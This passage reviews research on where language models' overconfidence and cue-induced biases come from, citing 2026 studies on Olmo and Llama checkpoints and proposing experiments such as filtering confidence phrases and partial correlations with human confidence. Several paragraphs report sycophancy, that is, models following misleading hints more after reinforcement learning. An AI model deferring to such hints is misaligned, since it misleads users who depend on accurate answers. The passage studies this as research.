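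In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), Vo, Dang and colleagues tracked a different bias, the tendency to repeat one answer, through the training stages of Olmo-3-7B. They made 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and counted how often the model kept giving the same answer. It did so on 17.8% of requests after pretraining, 35.8% after learning from example responses, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. But the share of requests on which it also kept that answer when the request was reworded rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. These results show how a single bias can begin in pretraining and later grow for other reasons, although repeating an answer isn't overconfidence.

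The prompt format can mislead researchers who compare checkpoints. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow misleading hints. Gupta and colleagues found that base models often do when prompted in plain text. In chat format, four of their six base models could hardly answer questions correctly, so there were few correct answers that a misleading hint could change. Researchers who study confidence could likewise mistake an effect of the format for an effect of post-training.

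A ceiling could have the opposite effect. If a model already gives 95% confidence for every answer before reinforcement learning, this stage can't raise its confidence much and will look harmless. Averages can also hide changes. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) trained confidence estimators on earlier checkpoints and tested them on later ones. These estimators did worse on a contrast set of questions than an estimator trained on the later checkpoints, even when calibration on the full set had little room to improve.

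### Removing statements of confidence from the text

To test whether models inherit overconfidence from phrases such as "I'm certain" and "90% sure", researchers could train two small models from scratch on the same text, with those phrases removed from one copy. If models do inherit it this way, the one trained on the filtered copy should be less overconfident.

The filtered model would also need to learn what a percentage means. Otherwise it might give meaningless numbers simply because it lacks the vocabulary. Researchers could teach both models with examples about dice and lotteries, where the chances are known and nobody makes overconfident claims.

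In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for inheritance without retraining the model. For each answer, they found training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and others that shared words with the request for confidence. They then estimated which of the two groups had more influence on the model's stated confidence.

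In OLMo2-7B, training texts related to the question had the larger estimated influence on the model's stated confidence 1.42 times as often as texts about confidence did. In OLMo2-13B, the ratio was only 0.78, which suggests that the larger model relied more on general ways of expressing confidence. But Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly, so retraining on filtered text would be a stronger test.

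The most likely misleading result is finding no effect because the study has too little statistical power. If filtering reduces overconfidence by 5 points but repeated training runs differ by 10 points, a study with one run of each model would probably miss the effect. The filter will also miss some confident statements, because people often express certainty by stating a claim without saying how sure they are.

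### Comparing people and models question by question

People and models may be overconfident on the same questions only because those questions are hard for both. To remove this shared difficulty, researchers can calculate a partial correlation:

(*r* − *p* × *m*) ÷ √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *m*²))

Here *r* is the correlation between people's and the model's confidence across questions, and *p* and *m* are the correlations of each with how easy the questions are. If *p* and *m* are both 0.7, a correlation of 0.5 between people and the model falls to 0.02 after controlling for difficulty, so difficulty explains nearly all of it. A correlation of 0.8 falls only to 0.61, so something else makes both people and the model confident about the same questions.

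If AI models and people share a mechanism, the correlation that remains after accounting for difficulty should be clearly positive, especially on questions with a tempting wrong answer. It should be close to zero if the mechanisms differ or there is only noise. Researchers need about 200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.2. They should measure difficulty with different people from those who give the confidence ratings. The measure also needs to be precise, because a rough one leaves some of the shared difficulty in the result.

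The questions should be new. A model that recognizes a famous test may remember which questions fool people and how confident people usually are, which could produce a false match. Even with new questions, a model could have learned from human text which topics people feel sure about, so this comparison would be most convincing in a model trained on filtered text.

### Estimating the share of each cause

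Most of these experiments will probably find more than one cause. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes models' cognitive biases to a combination of pretraining data, architecture and post-training. For overconfidence, rewards could raise the level while noise produces the slope.

Researchers can estimate the shares by removing causes separately and together. Suppose they train four versions of a model and find these levels of overconfidence, in percentage points:

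| | Human confidence language kept | Human confidence language removed |
|---|---|---|
| With preference training | 30 | 20 |
| Without preference training | 18 | 12 |

Preference training adds 12 points when the text contains human confidence language and 8 when it doesn't, for an average of 10. Confidence language adds 10 points with preference training and 6 without it, for an average of 8. The remaining 12 points come from something else, such as a shared mechanism or an unusually hard set of questions. Averaging is necessary because each cause adds more when the other is present, so removing them one at a time would count part of their combined effect twice.

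Researchers need to calculate luck's share of the slope separately. If the slope is 0.6 when they measure skill and overconfidence on the same questions, and 0.45 when they use separate questions, luck accounts for 0.15, or a quarter of the original slope. Noise in confidence could still account for some of the remaining 0.45.

Gupta and colleagues compared two models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made misleading hints more effective. When they swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between each model's two versions, the effect of a suggested answer moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

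Such shares don't have to add up to 100%, because several layers can carry the same effect in turn, and each can then seem to account for most of it. In one model, exchanging some random sets of layers worked about as well when the sets included a later layer that passes on the hint's effect.

The shares will also differ between models. Gupta and colleagues compared two assistants that different developers had built from the same Llama 3.1 base model. On the same questions, a misleading hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points more in one assistant than in the other.
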